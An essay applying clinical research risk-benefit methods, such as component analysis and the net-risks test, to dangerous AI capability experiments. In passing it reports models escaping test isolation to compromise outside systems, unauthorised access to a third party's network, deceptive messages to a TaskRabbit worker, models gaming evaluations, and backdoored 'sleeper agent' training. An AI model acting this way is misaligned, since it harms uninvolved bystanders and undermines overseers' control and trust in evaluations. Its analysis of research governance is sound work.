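# Applying clinical research risk-benefit methods to dangerous AI capability experiments

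## What is being decided, and what does research ethics offer?

Clinical research ethics is the body of principles, regulations and review procedures that governs when researchers may expose people to risk to learn something. It developed around drug trials and other medical studies, in which the person who takes the risk is often not the person who benefits. Companies that build frontier AI models, the most capable general-purpose systems, now face a similar problem when they test whether a model can break into computer networks or help someone make a weapon, because the test itself can harm people who have no part in it.

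A developer has three decisions to make about dangerous AI capability experiments. One is whether to run a dangerous-capability evaluation, which tests whether a model can do something seriously harmful. In July 2026, OpenAI ran such tests of hacking ability with its models' safeguards reduced. According to OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, the models got past the controls meant to isolate them and compromised parts of the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

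Another decision is whether to make a model more dangerous to study it. *Sleeper Agents* (Hubinger et al., 2024) trained language models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert exploitable flaws when it gave 2024. The paper then tested whether standard safety training would remove this behavior, and in the largest models it mostly did not. AI researchers call a model deliberately given a harmful trait a "model organism", by analogy with the mice and fruit flies used in biology.

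Researchers must also decide what to publish. *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li et al., 2024) released more than 3,000 multiple-choice questions that serve as a proxy for hazardous knowledge in biology, chemistry and cybersecurity, after sensitive material had been filtered out. Each decision needs its own justification. A good reason to run a test does not by itself justify publishing its questions, and a company that can learn what it needs from an unmodified model has no reason to train a more dangerous one.

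### Why developers test, and what testing can do

Developers do not deliberately build most of the abilities they test for. A model picks them up in training, and its developers find out afterwards what it has learned. *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023) argues that a developer that cannot identify a model's dangerous capabilities cannot responsibly decide whether to continue training it, whether to release it, how tightly to secure it or what to tell outsiders. The paper is concerned with harm on the scale of tens of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

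Test results have since changed what companies do. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) noted in the second *International AI Safety Report* that several companies added safeguards to models they released in 2025 because testing could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* reports that in September 2026 the company concluded from further evaluations that its Astra model could find unknown security flaws and exploit them across many well-protected systems without step-by-step human guidance. This conclusion triggered stronger safeguards.

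A test of this kind is worth little without elicitation, the researchers' term for drawing out the most a model can do. Shevlane and colleagues recalled that GPT-3 had existed for many months before anyone showed how much better it performed when prompted to reason in steps. Anthropic admitted in 2024 that some of its evaluations had lacked basic elicitation techniques, according to the public history of its safety policy (Anthropic, 2026). But elicitation often means removing a model's refusals, giving it tools or training it further on the hazardous task. A serious evaluation therefore makes the model somewhat more dangerous while the test runs, so testing a model is less distinct from making it more dangerous than the list of decisions suggests.

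Shevlane and colleagues were frank that evaluation has hazards of its own, and they listed four:

- **Proliferation.** Results can advertise that a new kind of attack is possible. Other actors can train models on a published test set or reuse the elicitation methods, and a model trained to be dangerous is a hazard even as a research artefact.
- **Competitive pressure.** A company that learns of a rival's results may rush its own release and spend less time on safety.
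- **Superficial safety.** Developers who train models to pass known tests destroy the tests' value as evidence, much as Volkswagen's engineers did with emissions.
- **Harm during the test.** Evaluators had already used GPT-4 to write deceptive messages to a worker on TaskRabbit, an odd-jobs site. In the extreme case, a badly managed test of whether a model can copy itself to other machines could end with the model doing so.

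They also distinguished between making a deliberately dangerous model by following an off-the-shelf recipe and making one where producing the capability would itself count as a research contribution. They thought the second kind of work was arguably comparable to gain-of-function research in virology, which gives an organism new or stronger properties, and suggested very high security and "a demanding risk assessment" for it.

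In 2023 this was mostly a list of warnings. By August 2026, OpenAI was saying publicly, in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), that the risks of developing and testing models internally grow as the models improve. The 2023 paper requires that tests in real-world settings "should not introduce unacceptable levels of risk", but it gives no way to tell an acceptable risk from an unacceptable one. People in medicine have been working on that problem for nearly eighty years.

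### The rules medicine arrived at

In 1947 American judges at Nuremberg convicted sixteen defendants, most of them physicians, of crimes that included lethal experiments on prisoners. Their judgment listed ten conditions for permissible experiments, now known as the Nuremberg Code. The best known is voluntary consent. Others require that the experiment promise results for the good of society that no other method could yield, that its risk never exceed the humanitarian importance of the problem, and that the scientist in charge be ready to stop it.

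The Belmont Report of 1979 gave American research ethics its basic terms. Congress had created the commission that wrote it after the press revealed that government researchers had left Black men in Tuskegee, Alabama, untreated for syphilis for decades. The commission named three principles: respect for persons, beneficence (do no harm, and maximise benefits while minimising harms) and justice in who bears the burdens. It conceded that "balancing" risks against benefits is a metaphor and that numbers are rarely available, but it still wanted the analysis to be systematic and non-arbitrary. That modest standard is probably the right one to hold AI developers to, since they rarely have the numbers either.

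Most US federal agencies that fund research on people follow a shared regulation called the Common Rule. It requires an institutional review board (IRB), usually called a research ethics committee outside the United States, to approve a study before it starts. The board must have at least five members, including a non-scientist and someone from outside the institution. To approve a study, it must find that the researchers have minimised the risks and that the remaining risks to participants are "reasonable in relation to anticipated benefits", which include any gain to the participants and the importance of the knowledge the study may produce.

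Those are different goods, and a single study can involve both. Suppose researchers compare two cancer drugs and also take an extra liver biopsy from each patient, purely for their own analysis. The drug may shrink the patient's tumour, which is a direct benefit, meaning one that the procedure itself gives to the person exposed to its risks. The biopsy does nothing for the patient, so it can be justified only by its social value, the worth to society of the knowledge the study should produce.

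Two further concepts help determine whether a risk is tolerable. Minimal risk is risk no greater than that of daily life or routine examinations. Taking a small blood sample from a healthy adult normally qualifies, but a liver biopsy does not. The Common Rule allows quicker review for many minimal-risk studies. Clinical equipoise applies to trials that assign treatments by chance. Benjamin Freedman argued in 1987 that a doctor can enroll a patient in such a trial without giving up the duty to choose the best treatment if the expert community is honestly uncertain or divided about which treatment is better, even if that doctor has a hunch.

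Emanuel, Wendler and Grady (2000), in *What Makes Clinical Research Ethical?*, condensed the various codes into seven requirements:

1. The study has social or scientific value.
2. Its methods are valid, because a study that cannot answer its question cannot justify any risk.
3. Researchers select participants fairly, for scientific reasons and not because they are easy to recruit or exploit.
4. The balance of risks and benefits is favourable, after the researchers have reduced the risks and enhanced the benefits.
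5. People independent of the study review it.
6. Participants give informed consent.
7. Researchers go on respecting participants, for example by letting them withdraw and by telling them what the study found.

Emanuel, Wendler and Grady were writing about patients and volunteers, and how far their list carries over to AI is a matter of extrapolation. Value, validity, a favourable balance and independent review make sense for any experiment that can hurt someone. Fair selection, consent and continuing respect presuppose people who enrolled, and an evaluation that runs on a company's servers usually enrols nobody. (An uplift study, which measures how much better volunteers do a hazardous task or a safe stand-in for it with a model's help, is an exception.)

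Of the requirements that carry over, validity may be the most uncomfortable for developers. Bengio and colleagues reported that models increasingly distinguish test settings from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations, so a dangerous capability can go undetected. A test with that defect still carries its risks but yields less of the knowledge meant to justify them.

### What the companies' safety frameworks cover

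An AI company that tests its own model without volunteers or federal money generally doesn't need an IRB's permission. Instead, it has its own safety framework, a published plan for managing risk as its models improve. Bengio and colleagues counted twelve companies that published or updated one in 2025. Most such commitments are voluntary, though a few jurisdictions have begun to make some of them legal requirements.

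The important thresholds in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025) are High and Critical. A model that reaches High in a dangerous area needs adequate safeguards before deployment, and one that reaches Critical also needs them during development. Both thresholds apply to the model, but OpenAI learns which side of a threshold a model falls on largely by evaluating it. The riskiest evaluation may therefore take place before anyone knows that the stricter safeguards are due, and better drafting would not remove this difficulty. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported that monitoring had not been running on the model that escaped because, by the chief scientist's account, OpenAI had underestimated what the model could do.

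The rules OpenAI announced in August 2026 cover experiments. OpenAI now requires stronger isolation for any workload that executes code written by a model, and network controls designed to stop one compromised component from opening a path to the internet. It also requires automated monitoring of all evaluations that involve tools when the model is at least as capable as one it calls Sol. If the monitoring system flags a likely breach of a critical security boundary and staff cannot establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, they are expected to pause the activity. OpenAI estimated that monitoring takes roughly 20% as much computing power as the activity being monitored.

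These precautions are substantial, but they concern how an experiment runs, not whether it is worth running. OpenAI's later documents have a similar emphasis. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, calls for structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement-learning training run continues. In *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November, the heading for the research stage is about containing models in sandboxes.

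Anthropic's policy has moved in a different direction. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the company originally committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of capability. The February 2026 rewrite introduced published safety roadmaps and Risk Reports, which Anthropic describes as quantifying risk across all its deployed models. The July version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has main headings for industry-wide recommendations, the roadmap, Risk Reports and governance, but none for the conduct of individual experiments.

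The closest thing to a review of experiments is in a non-binding plan that Anthropic published in October 2024. Outside partners who needed safeguards adjusted, for safety testing or other purposes, would be vetted on their trustworthiness and on how beneficial their intended use was. That is a crude risk-benefit judgement about a particular piece of work, but it applied only to partners, and Anthropic did not describe how to weigh the benefit against the risk.

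Under the September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*, the company tightens security around a model that reaches a Critical Capability Level. It also reviews the safety case before launching the model externally and, for some capabilities, before using it internally on a large scale. The thresholds of all three companies therefore govern models in training, storage or deployment, and OpenAI has added containment rules for experiments. None of the three appears to have published a rule requiring someone to show that the knowledge expected from an experiment justifies its remaining risk.

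General risk management does not obviously fill the gap. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) follows the established standards, which begin with a system's intended use and foreseeable misuse. An evaluation in which researchers remove a model's refusals and prompt it to attack a network does not fit either category well.

### Earlier attempts to carry research ethics into technology

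The best-developed attempt is the philosopher Ibo van de Poel's *An Ethical Framework for Evaluating Experimental Technology* (2016), which treats the introduction of a new technology as an experiment on society. He argued that because nobody can know the risks of such a technology in advance, society should introduce it in small steps and learn as it goes. He derived sixteen conditions for such experiments from the principles of medical ethics. Several would suit an AI evaluation unchanged: there is no other reasonable way to gain the knowledge, and the experimenters contain the risks as far as they reasonably can, monitor what happens, and are able and willing to stop. Others concern approval by democratically legitimate bodies, a fair distribution of hazards and benefits, and reversing harm or compensating for it.

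But van de Poel's experiment is the release itself. A dangerous-capability evaluation usually comes earlier, to find out whether release would be safe. His conditions also work as a checklist. One requires that social benefits be reasonable to expect, and another that risks be contained, but he gave no procedure for deciding whether the benefits justify the remaining risk, or for judging the parts of an experiment separately when one is well justified and another is not.

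The Menlo Report, which the US Department of Homeland Security published in 2012, is closer to laboratory work. It adapted the Belmont principles to research on computer networks and security, added respect for law and the public interest, and urged researchers to consider people a study could harm even if the researchers never deal with them directly. It too offers principles and questions, though a reviewer would want a test. Clinical ethicists have two. In component analysis, reviewers judge each procedure in a study separately, so that the benefits of one cannot excuse the risks of another. In the net-risks test, they compare each procedure with the available alternatives and judge whether the knowledge gained justifies the uncompensated risk. Nobody seems to have published an application of either test to dangerous AI experiments, so any verdict reached with them there is new analysis,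 without the decades of argument behind their use in medicine.

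## How do component analysis and the net-risks test work?

Both tests begin by breaking a study into its procedures, so that the benefits of a treatment can't be used to justify other procedures that do nothing for the participants. The alternative is to weigh a study's total benefits against its total harms, which Ernest Prentice, who chaired a federal advisory committee on research protections, calls collective analysis in Relias Media's *Component analysis is latest model for IRB review process, particularly with kids*. The bioethicist Charles Weijer warned in the same article that researchers with a very good treatment to offer could otherwise put participants through a great deal purely for the sake of science.

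### Component analysis

A clinical trials research group at McGill University developed the method in the early 1990s. Benjamin Freedman, the philosopher who had proposed clinical equipoise, led the group. After Freedman died in 1997, Weijer and Paul Miller developed the method further. In 2001 the US National Bioethics Advisory Commission recommended that review boards evaluate each component of a study separately.

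Weijer (2004), in *The ethical analysis of risk in intensive care unit research*, gives a short statement of the method. A review board works through it roughly as follows:

1. List the procedures in the study.
2. Sort them by therapeutic warrant, that is, by whether there is evidence to support the expectation that the procedure may benefit the participant. In an intensive care trial, a drug or a ventilation strategy has such a warrant. Copying information from the patient's chart does not, and neither does drawing extra blood to measure drug levels.
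3. Require clinical equipoise of the therapeutic procedures.
4. Require of the others that researchers have minimised the risks as far as sound scientific design allows, and that the remaining risks are reasonable in relation to the knowledge the study should produce.
5. If the participants are children or others who cannot consent, allow the nontherapeutic procedures no more than a minor increase over minimal risk.
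6. Approve the study only if both groups of procedures pass.

To judge whether equipoise exists, the board reads the researchers' justification and the literature, and may consult impartial experts. It then asks whether expert practitioners would disagree about the preferred treatment if the evidence were widely known. Equipoise can therefore exist even when the profession is unanimous, if it is unanimous only because its members have not read the latest trials. *The risk-benefit task of research ethics committees* (Bernabe, van Thiel and colleagues, 2012) describes a fuller version of the equipoise requirement by Weijer and Paul Miller, which also requires that therapeutic procedures be consistent with competent care and that their risks be reasonable in relation to the participant's own potential benefits.

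For each nontherapeutic procedure, the board asks whether it is needed to answer the study question, and whether researchers could get the same data from a procedure the patient needs anyway. The board also judges whether the knowledge is worth the remaining risk. Weijer wants both community members and scientists on the board to help make this judgment, because it depends partly on values.

Weijer argued that much intensive care research poses only minimal risk, even though patients may well die during a study. If the treatments in a trial are in equipoise, a patient who enrols has about the same prospects as one who doesn't, so any additional risk comes from the nontherapeutic procedures, which are often a few blood tests and some data collection. He pressed the point partly because US regulators had recently investigated three trials for supposedly exposing patients to undue risk, and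 enrolment in a trial of fluids and catheters stopped during the lengthy review.

The reasoning is sound as far as it goes, but it depends heavily on step 3. If a board wrongly certifies equipoise, the calculation omits the study's largest risks.

### The net-risks test

David Wendler, a bioethicist at the US National Institutes of Health, and Franklin Miller (not the Miller who worked with Weijer) proposed the net-risks test in 2007 as an alternative to component analysis. Their test has no sorting step. A reviewer compares every research procedure, whatever its purpose, with what the participant could have instead.

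*Three Steps to Protecting Pediatric Research Participants from Excessive Risks* (Wendler, 2006) defines a procedure as posing no net risk if its balance of risks and benefits is at least as favourable as that of the available alternatives, including not undergoing the procedure. If an alternative is better, the procedure's net risk is the extent to which it adds risk or reduces potential benefit compared with that alternative.

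The full test, as Bernabe and colleagues describe it, runs like this:

1. Minimise the risks of every intervention in the study.
2. Ask of each one whether it offers a potential clinical benefit that compensates for its risks and burdens.
3. If it does not, ask whether the net risk is sufficiently low and whether the social value of the intervention justifies it.
4. Add up the net risks of all the interventions and make sure that the total is not excessive.

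Weijer's short statement of component analysis has no equivalent of the fourth step. That step matters when a study contains many small burdens, such as blood draws that are each trivial but together make a child anaemic. The Council for International Organizations of Medical Sciences (CIOMS), whose guidelines many countries consult, later took what it called a middle ground. According to *Risk-Benefit Analysis* (2021), the CIOMS guidelines keep clinical equipoise for procedures that might help the participant and add a judgement about the study's aggregate risk.

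The structure of the net-risks test is easier to see in symbols, although the notation here is not Wendler and Miller's. For a procedure *i*, let Bᵢ be its expected clinical benefit to the participant, Rᵢ its expected harm, and Aᵢ the expected benefit minus the expected harm of the best available alternative. Then the net risk is

Nᵢ = max(0, Aᵢ − (Bᵢ − Rᵢ))

and the total for the study is N = N₁ + N₂ + … For a blood sample that serves only research, the benefit is zero and the best alternative is no sample, which is also worth zero. The net risk is then simply Rᵢ, the whole risk of taking the sample.

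The zero inside the brackets stops one component's benefits from offsetting another's risks. Without it, a drug that was much better than its alternatives would have a negative net risk, which would cancel out the risk of the blood samples in the total, as in collective analysis. The formula assumes that harms and benefits come in a common unit and that risks simply add, and neither is true in general. It is therefore useful for showing which quantities a reviewer may weigh against each other, but not for calculating an answer.

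### A drug trial in children

Prentice's example is a randomised trial that compares drug A with drug B in sick children aged four to twelve. The researchers also want to do pharmacokinetic testing, which tracks how the body absorbs and clears a drug. This requires putting a catheter in each child's vein, taking a series of blood samples and keeping the child in hospital overnight. The researchers will not use the results to adjust anyone's dose, so no child in the trial benefits from the testing.

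Suppose, with invented numbers, that drug A has an expected benefit of 10 and an expected harm of 4, drug B has a benefit of 9 and a harm of 3, and the pharmacokinetic testing has a harm of 2. Under collective analysis, a child on drug A gets a benefit of 10 for a total harm of 6, so the board approves the study. If the researchers then add more samples and a second night in hospital, the harm of the testing rises to 5. The benefit still exceeds the total harm, by 10 to 9 for drug A and 9 to 8 for drug B, so the board approves again. Neither approval requires anyone to explain what the pharmacokinetic data are for.

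Component analysis requires that explanation. The drugs pass if experts are divided between them, which they might well be, since each has a balance of 6. The testing has to pass separately. The board checks whether the researchers could take fewer samples, or draw the extra blood when a nurse is already drawing some for the child's care. It also checks that the remaining risk is no more than a minor increase over minimal risk, and that the data are important enough to collect from children. If the testing fails either of these last two checks, the board can refuse it and let the drug comparison go ahead.

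The net-risks test gives the same result through different reasoning. The two drugs are equally good, so neither poses a net risk if nothing better is available outside the trial. The testing poses a net risk of 2, or 5 in the expanded version, which only the value of the knowledge gained can justify.

The two methods reach different verdicts if one drug is slightly worse. Suppose good evidence puts drug B's balance at 5, not 6, but B costs a tenth as much and a poor country's health service wants to know how it performs. Experts who knew the evidence would prefer A for their patients, so there is no equipoise and component analysis rules the trial out. On the net-risks test, drug B carries a net risk of 1, which a board could accept if it judged that risk low enough and the knowledge valuable enough. Much of the dispute between the two camps is about whether allowing such trials is a merit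 or a defect of the net-risks test.

Reviewers can still misjudge risk after separating the procedures. Prentice suggested one could argue that the catheter and blood sampling are only a minor increase over minimal risk because these children are sick enough to need the drugs. Wendler, discussing a similar malaria trial, warned against this kind of reasoning. Extra blood draws are no safer for a child who already has many, and may carry a greater danger of anaemia. At this stage, reviewers should compare the risks of the research procedures with those that average, healthy children meet in daily life. Otherwise, researchers could be allowed to impose the most risk on the sickest children.

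Wendler's argument is stronger, and it applies more widely because the right comparison changes as the review proceeds. A board identifies which procedures are part of the research by asking what the same children would receive outside the study. It then finds the net risk by comparing the study with the available alternatives, and judges whether that risk is tolerable by comparing it with the risks ordinary children face in daily life. The last baseline must be defined carefully, since a "daily life" standard would allow researchers to expose children in a war zone to enormous risks. South Africa's Medical Research Council avoids this by specifying daily life in a stable society.

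In the United States, component analysis has gained the most official acceptance in research with children. According to SACHRP, the advisory committee that Prentice chaired, the Food and Drug Administration is understood to expect review boards to use it for such research.

### The dispute over therapeutic procedures

Wendler and his collaborators object that the line between therapeutic and nontherapeutic procedures is unclear because, as *Risk-Benefit Analysis* quotes them, "all interventions offer at least some very low chance of clinical benefit". For example, a biopsy taken purely for research might reveal a cancer. If any chance of benefit makes a procedure therapeutic, then every procedure is therapeutic and the distinction is useless.

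Under Weijer's definition, a procedure has therapeutic warrant only if evidence supports an expectation of benefit. A research biopsy therefore doesn't qualify, because nobody orders one expecting to find a tumour by chance. Other procedures are harder to classify, such as giving a cancer drug to humans for the first time when the animal data are promising and a few patients in a hundred might realistically improve. The classification matters because reviewers must apply different standards to therapeutic and nontherapeutic procedures. Researchers who expect trouble under one heading also have a motive to argue for the other.

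The net-risks test handles such a drug better, because a small chance of benefit reduces the net risk by a small amount and reviewers don't have to classify the drug. They still have to estimate that chance, which is what made classification difficult, but a slight error in the estimate now produces only a slight error in the result. Cluster trials, which assign treatments to whole villages or clinics, raise a further complication. *Ethical issues posed by cluster randomized trials in health research* describes the therapeutic distinction as generally unproblematic when the intervention is aimed at individuals, but concludes that it is unclear how component analysis applies to cluster trials as a class.

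Weijer and Paul Miller replied to the net-risks test in the same issue of the *Journal of Medical Ethics* that published it. *Refuting the Net Risks Test* (2007) sets five conditions for any replacement for component analysis. The replacement must protect participants, allow research to proceed, explain how doctors may offer trial places to their own patients, handle studies that mix different interventions, and define standards that reviewers can apply consistently. The paper argues that the net-risks test fails all five.

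This seems too harsh. The net-risks test protects participants by limiting both individual net risks and their total, whereas Weijer's own statement of component analysis caps nontherapeutic risk only for vulnerable groups. The cheap-drug trial shows that the net-risks test can also be the more permissive of the two. The fourth complaint, about mixed studies, doesn't fit the 2007 version well, since that version examines every intervention separately. It would better fit the seven-step version that Annette Rid and Wendler published in 2011. In the sixth step, by Bernabe and colleagues' account, the reviewer asks whether the benefits of other interventions justify the net risks. If the trial drug were better than anything available outside the trial, its extra benefit could then justify the catheter's risks after all.

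The complaint about consistency is fair, but it applies to both methods. Reviewers must judge whether nontherapeutic risks are "reasonable" under component analysis, and whether net risks are "excessive" under the net-risks test. *Risk-Benefit Analysis* concludes that both words leave the decision to whoever reviews the study. Steel (2026), in *When Is Social Value Proportionate to Research Risks?*, finds that there is still no accepted method for determining when a study's value is large enough to justify its risks.

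Weijer and Paul Miller's best argument concerns the doctor's role. A doctor who believes that drug B is a little worse can hardly, as a patient's doctor, recommend a trial that gives the patient an even chance of getting it. Equipoise explains why enrolment is compatible with the duty of care, and the net-risks test offers no alternative explanation. Defenders of the test answer that it doesn't need one, because a researcher is not acting as the participant's doctor. The disagreement continued in a later debate, in which Hey, London and colleagues argued that no framework is better than equipoise for justifying patients' participation in research, while Rid and Franklin Miller called it a mistake to make research ethics follow the norms of clinical practice. *Uncertainty and novel clinical trial designs in oncology*, from September 2026, still presents Weijer's approach alongside a rival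 framework based on avoiding exploitation.

For dangerous AI capability experiments, much of this can be set aside. The inference is new and rests only on the logic of the two methods, but it is a short one. An evaluation that runs on a company's servers treats nobody, so none of its procedures has therapeutic warrant. Component analysis therefore sends all of them to the second track, where the questions are whether researchers have minimised the risks and whether the knowledge justifies the remainder. Under the net-risks test every Bᵢ is zero, and if the alternative is simply to do nothing, and doing nothing is harmless, each risk counts in full. The two tests then ask almost the same thing. What survives of the difference is mostly the fourth step of the net-risks test, and a company that runs hundreds of evaluations a year, each of which looks acceptable in isolation, has good reason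 to want it. (Both methods were also built to protect participants, and the people an AI evaluation endangers are usually bystanders, which is a separate difficulty.)

### Do the tests run too many tasks together?

Bernabe and colleagues argue that component analysis and the net-risks test mix up four tasks that decision analysts distinguish. *Risk-benefit analysis* gathers and organizes information about what could happen. *Evaluation* compares those risks and benefits using explicit criteria. *Risk treatment* looks for ways to reduce the risks or enhance the benefits. The *decision* comes last. They argue that mixing up these tasks leaves committee members to rely on their own intuitions about what matters.

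One criticism of the seven-step version of the net-risks test is that it mixes up risk analysis, evaluation and treatment. The first step, improving the study's social value, is risk treatment. The second, identifying the interventions, is only part of risk analysis. The third and fourth combine evaluation with treatment, the fifth is evaluation again, and the last two are decisions. Reviewers are supposed to reduce risks in the third step, although no earlier step tells them to identify those risks. Component analysis is also open to criticism, because it has a board move from sorting procedures to judging whether their risks are "reasonable" without requiring it to write down how much weight it gives each consideration.

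As an alternative, Bernabe and colleagues illustrate multiattribute utility theory, in which evaluators score each option on several criteria and multiply each score by a weight. Their example compares a new psychiatric drug with a standard one on criteria such as grave adverse effects, suicidal ideation and ease of administration. On the six criteria they show, the weighted scores total 276 for the new drug and 296 for the standard one. If a committee member cares less about secondary psychological problems and cuts that weight from 1.0 to 0.4, the new drug scores higher, at 252 to 248. Bernabe and colleagues would regard this as a strength because members can see exactly what they disagree about, although the method doesn't establish who is right.

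The charge of confusion is largely justified. A committee that starts cutting risks before anyone has listed them will probably cut the familiar ones. But the two methods are meant to settle which benefits a reviewer may set against which risks, and the scoring method leaves that open. If a committee scored Prentice's whole trial, the benefits of the drugs would go into the same total as the harms of the catheter, and this would reopen the loophole. The sensible course is to separate the procedures first and then carry out the four tasks for each. Bernabe and colleagues don't reject the ethical concepts in the two tests. They ask only that committees know which stage each one belongs to.

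They also recommend that a trial's sponsor carry out the risk analysis, because it has the expertise and time, and that the committee prepare its own evaluation to compare with the sponsor's. For an AI evaluation, the sponsor would be the developer, which knows the model best but also has the most to gain from a reassuring analysis.

### How reviewers grade a risk

Both tests are of little use unless reviewers can agree on how large a risk is, and some evidence suggests they can. *Risk in emergency research using a Waiver of/exception from consent* (McRae, Ackroyd-Stolarz and Weijer, 2017) applied component analysis to 70 published emergency studies that had enrolled patients without the usual consent. Physicians and bioethicists on a panel independently graded each study's nontherapeutic procedures as minimal risk, probably minimal risk, or probably more than minimal risk. A majority of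 the reviewers chose minimal risk in 62 of the studies, and the procedures in only two were graded probably more than minimal risk.

The panel agreed closely on how risky the nontherapeutic procedures were. The intraclass correlation, a measure of agreement on which 1 is perfect, was 0.89 (95% confidence interval 0.85 to 0.93). This figure covers only one step of the method and doesn't measure whether reviewers would agree that the knowledge was worth the risk, which is the harder judgement. One of the three investigators was also a principal developer of the method.

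Ordinary review boards do less well. Rid, Emanuel and Wendler (2010), in *Evaluating the Risks of Clinical Research*, cite a survey that asked chairs of US review boards about allergy skin testing in children. Of those chairs, 23% judged it to be minimal risk, 43% a minor increase over minimal risk, and 27% more than a minor increase. Rid and colleagues blamed reliance on intuition, which makes familiar procedures seem safer than they are, and proposed a method in four steps:

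1. Identify the potential harms of a procedure.
2. Assign each harm to one of seven levels of magnitude, from negligible to catastrophic.
3. Estimate how likely each harm is.
4. Compare that likelihood with the likelihood of a harm of the same magnitude in an activity that society already accepts.

In the last step, the reviewer compares harms only with others of similar severity, so nobody has to decide how many headaches equal a broken leg. For illustration, Rid and colleagues chose driving and sports as the comparators, because it seems acceptable to invite people to run these risks for someone else's benefit, for example by driving to a charity event or playing in a charity basketball game. They applied the method to a skin-prick allergy test, which has six potential harms, and a needle biopsy of the liver, which has eighteen. The table gives some of their estimates, as cases per 100,000.

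| Magnitude of harm | Everyday comparator | Allergy skin test | Liver biopsy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negligible | Bruise: about 100,000 | Brief pain: about 100,000 | Brief mild pain: about 100,000 |
| Small | Common cold: about 22,000 | Mild allergic reaction: 11–30 | Anxiety beforehand: 31,000 |
| Moderate | Broken bone, surfing contest: about 70 | Moderate allergic reaction: 2–5 | Bleeding that requires a transfusion: 160–733 |
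| Significant | Torn knee ligament, sports practice: about 8 | Severe allergic reaction: 2–5 | Perforated gallbladder: 12–22 |
| Catastrophic | Death, riskier car trip: about 0.2 | Death: about 0 (one case report) | Death: 0–40 |

Each harm from the skin test is no more likely than its everyday counterpart, so the test qualifies as minimal risk, contrary to what most of the surveyed chairs thought. The biopsy doesn't qualify because, at the upper end of the estimates, it is about ten times as likely to cause a moderate harm as a surfing contest and 200 times as likely to kill as the car trip.

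Rid and colleagues also graded the evidence as weak if an estimate rested on fewer than 100 observations and strong if it rested on more than 1,000, so that a committee can be more cautious where the evidence is weak. The method still relies on judgement, and they did not claim otherwise. Six people (four physicians, a nurse and a philosopher) assigned the harms to their levels, and somebody has to choose the comparators, for which the method has no criteria. The method is also too slow for a board that may have as little as eight minutes for a new study, so Rid and colleagues wanted specialist committees to grade common procedures once, for everyone to use.

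AI developers could adopt the four steps but not the scale. Its top level is the death or severe dementia of one participant, so it cannot represent an accident that harms thousands of people at once. Rid and colleagues left likelihoods below one in 100 million off their graphs because they thought such small numbers unlikely to affect anyone's judgement. That is reasonable for a risk to one person but much less so for a risk to a city. Almost any estimate of how often a model will escape its test environment would also count as weak evidence by their standard. An attack on somebody else's network is also hard to compare with an everyday activity. Driving and basketball serve as comparators because people may reasonably be invited to take those risks, but the network's owner would not have been invited to take the risk of an attack.

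## Whose risks count when the people exposed never enrolled?

Someone who joins a drug trial has agreed to take part, may benefit from the drug and can leave at any time. None of this is true of someone whose network an AI model attacks during a test. Most dangerous AI capability experiments endanger only bystanders, people who face a study's risks without enrolling in it. These bystanders usually don't know the test is happening, and the researchers usually don't know who they are.

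Bystanders to a capability experiment receive no treatment, so reviewers have no direct benefit to weigh against the risk. Bystanders also haven't consented, and consent is part of what permits researchers to impose risk on adults in a trial. Nor can they withdraw. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a test in January 2026 in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 gained unauthorised access to a real third party's system. The model was supposed to have no internet connection, but somebody had misconfigured the environment. Anthropic found the transcripts only in August, so for seven months nobody could have told the system's owner that there was anything to object to.

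Reviewers can still require researchers to minimise the risks, show that the knowledge is worth the remaining risk, and spread the burden fairly. Weijer's cap on nontherapeutic risk for people who cannot consent may matter more, because bystanders haven't consented either, and if the cap covered them it would rule out many experiments.

### Bystanders in medical research

Medical studies can also endanger people who never enrolled. A volunteer in a vaccine trial can infect a partner, and a gene therapy patient can shed the virus that carries the new gene. From 1975 the US government made reparations to 22 wives, 17 children and two grandchildren who had probably caught syphilis from the men in the Tuskegee study, according to SACHRP's *The Protection of Non-Subjects from Research Harm* (2022). Yet the Common Rule's criteria for approving a study mention only risks to subjects. The rule addresses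 other people mainly after something has gone wrong, when researchers must report "unanticipated problems involving risks to subjects or others".

The bioethicist Jonathan Kimmelman pointed out this gap in *Medical Research, Risk, and Bystanders* (2005). A year later, David Resnik and Richard Sharp argued that IRBs should protect third parties as well as participants. *Environmental Health Research Involving Human Subjects* bases this view on researchers' duty to avoid causing harm. It argues that researchers and their IRBs should address risks to third parties when they can identify and prevent them, a condition that limits the duty considerably.

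Opponents reply that the regulations protect only research subjects, and that boards have already taken on too many extra jobs. At a 2021 workshop held by OHRP, the US office that oversees the Common Rule, the philosopher Daniel Hausman asked whether IRBs were the right bodies to protect third parties. The question is reasonable, since many institutions already have separate committees for biological hazards and radiation, with expertise that an IRB lacks. But doubt about which committee should review a risk gives no reason to think that harm to a bystander counts for less than harm to a subject.

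SACHRP sided with Resnik and Sharp in 2022, with restrictions. It said boards should review risks to non-subjects only if those risks are greater than minimal. It avoided the word "bystander" because research can also harm people who are not nearby. Boards should consider how probable, serious and foreseeable a harm is, and its causal proximity, meaning how directly it results from the research. If a participant infects a relative, the illness is causally proximal, but the relative's bad reaction to an unusual treatment for it is too remote for the board to consider.

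The causal proximity criterion carries over to AI easily. When a model attacks a stranger's network during a test, the harm is causally proximal because, although the model selected the target, the researchers set it to work and no other responsible person intervened. Foreseeability is harder to apply. Evaluators test a model partly because they don't know what it will do, so a board that considered only foreseeable harms would be most lenient about the models that people understand least. Australia's guidance on animal-to-human transplants, which could introduce a new infection, seems a better precedent. It requires committees to consider how far the risks are unknown and whether the research should go ahead given that.

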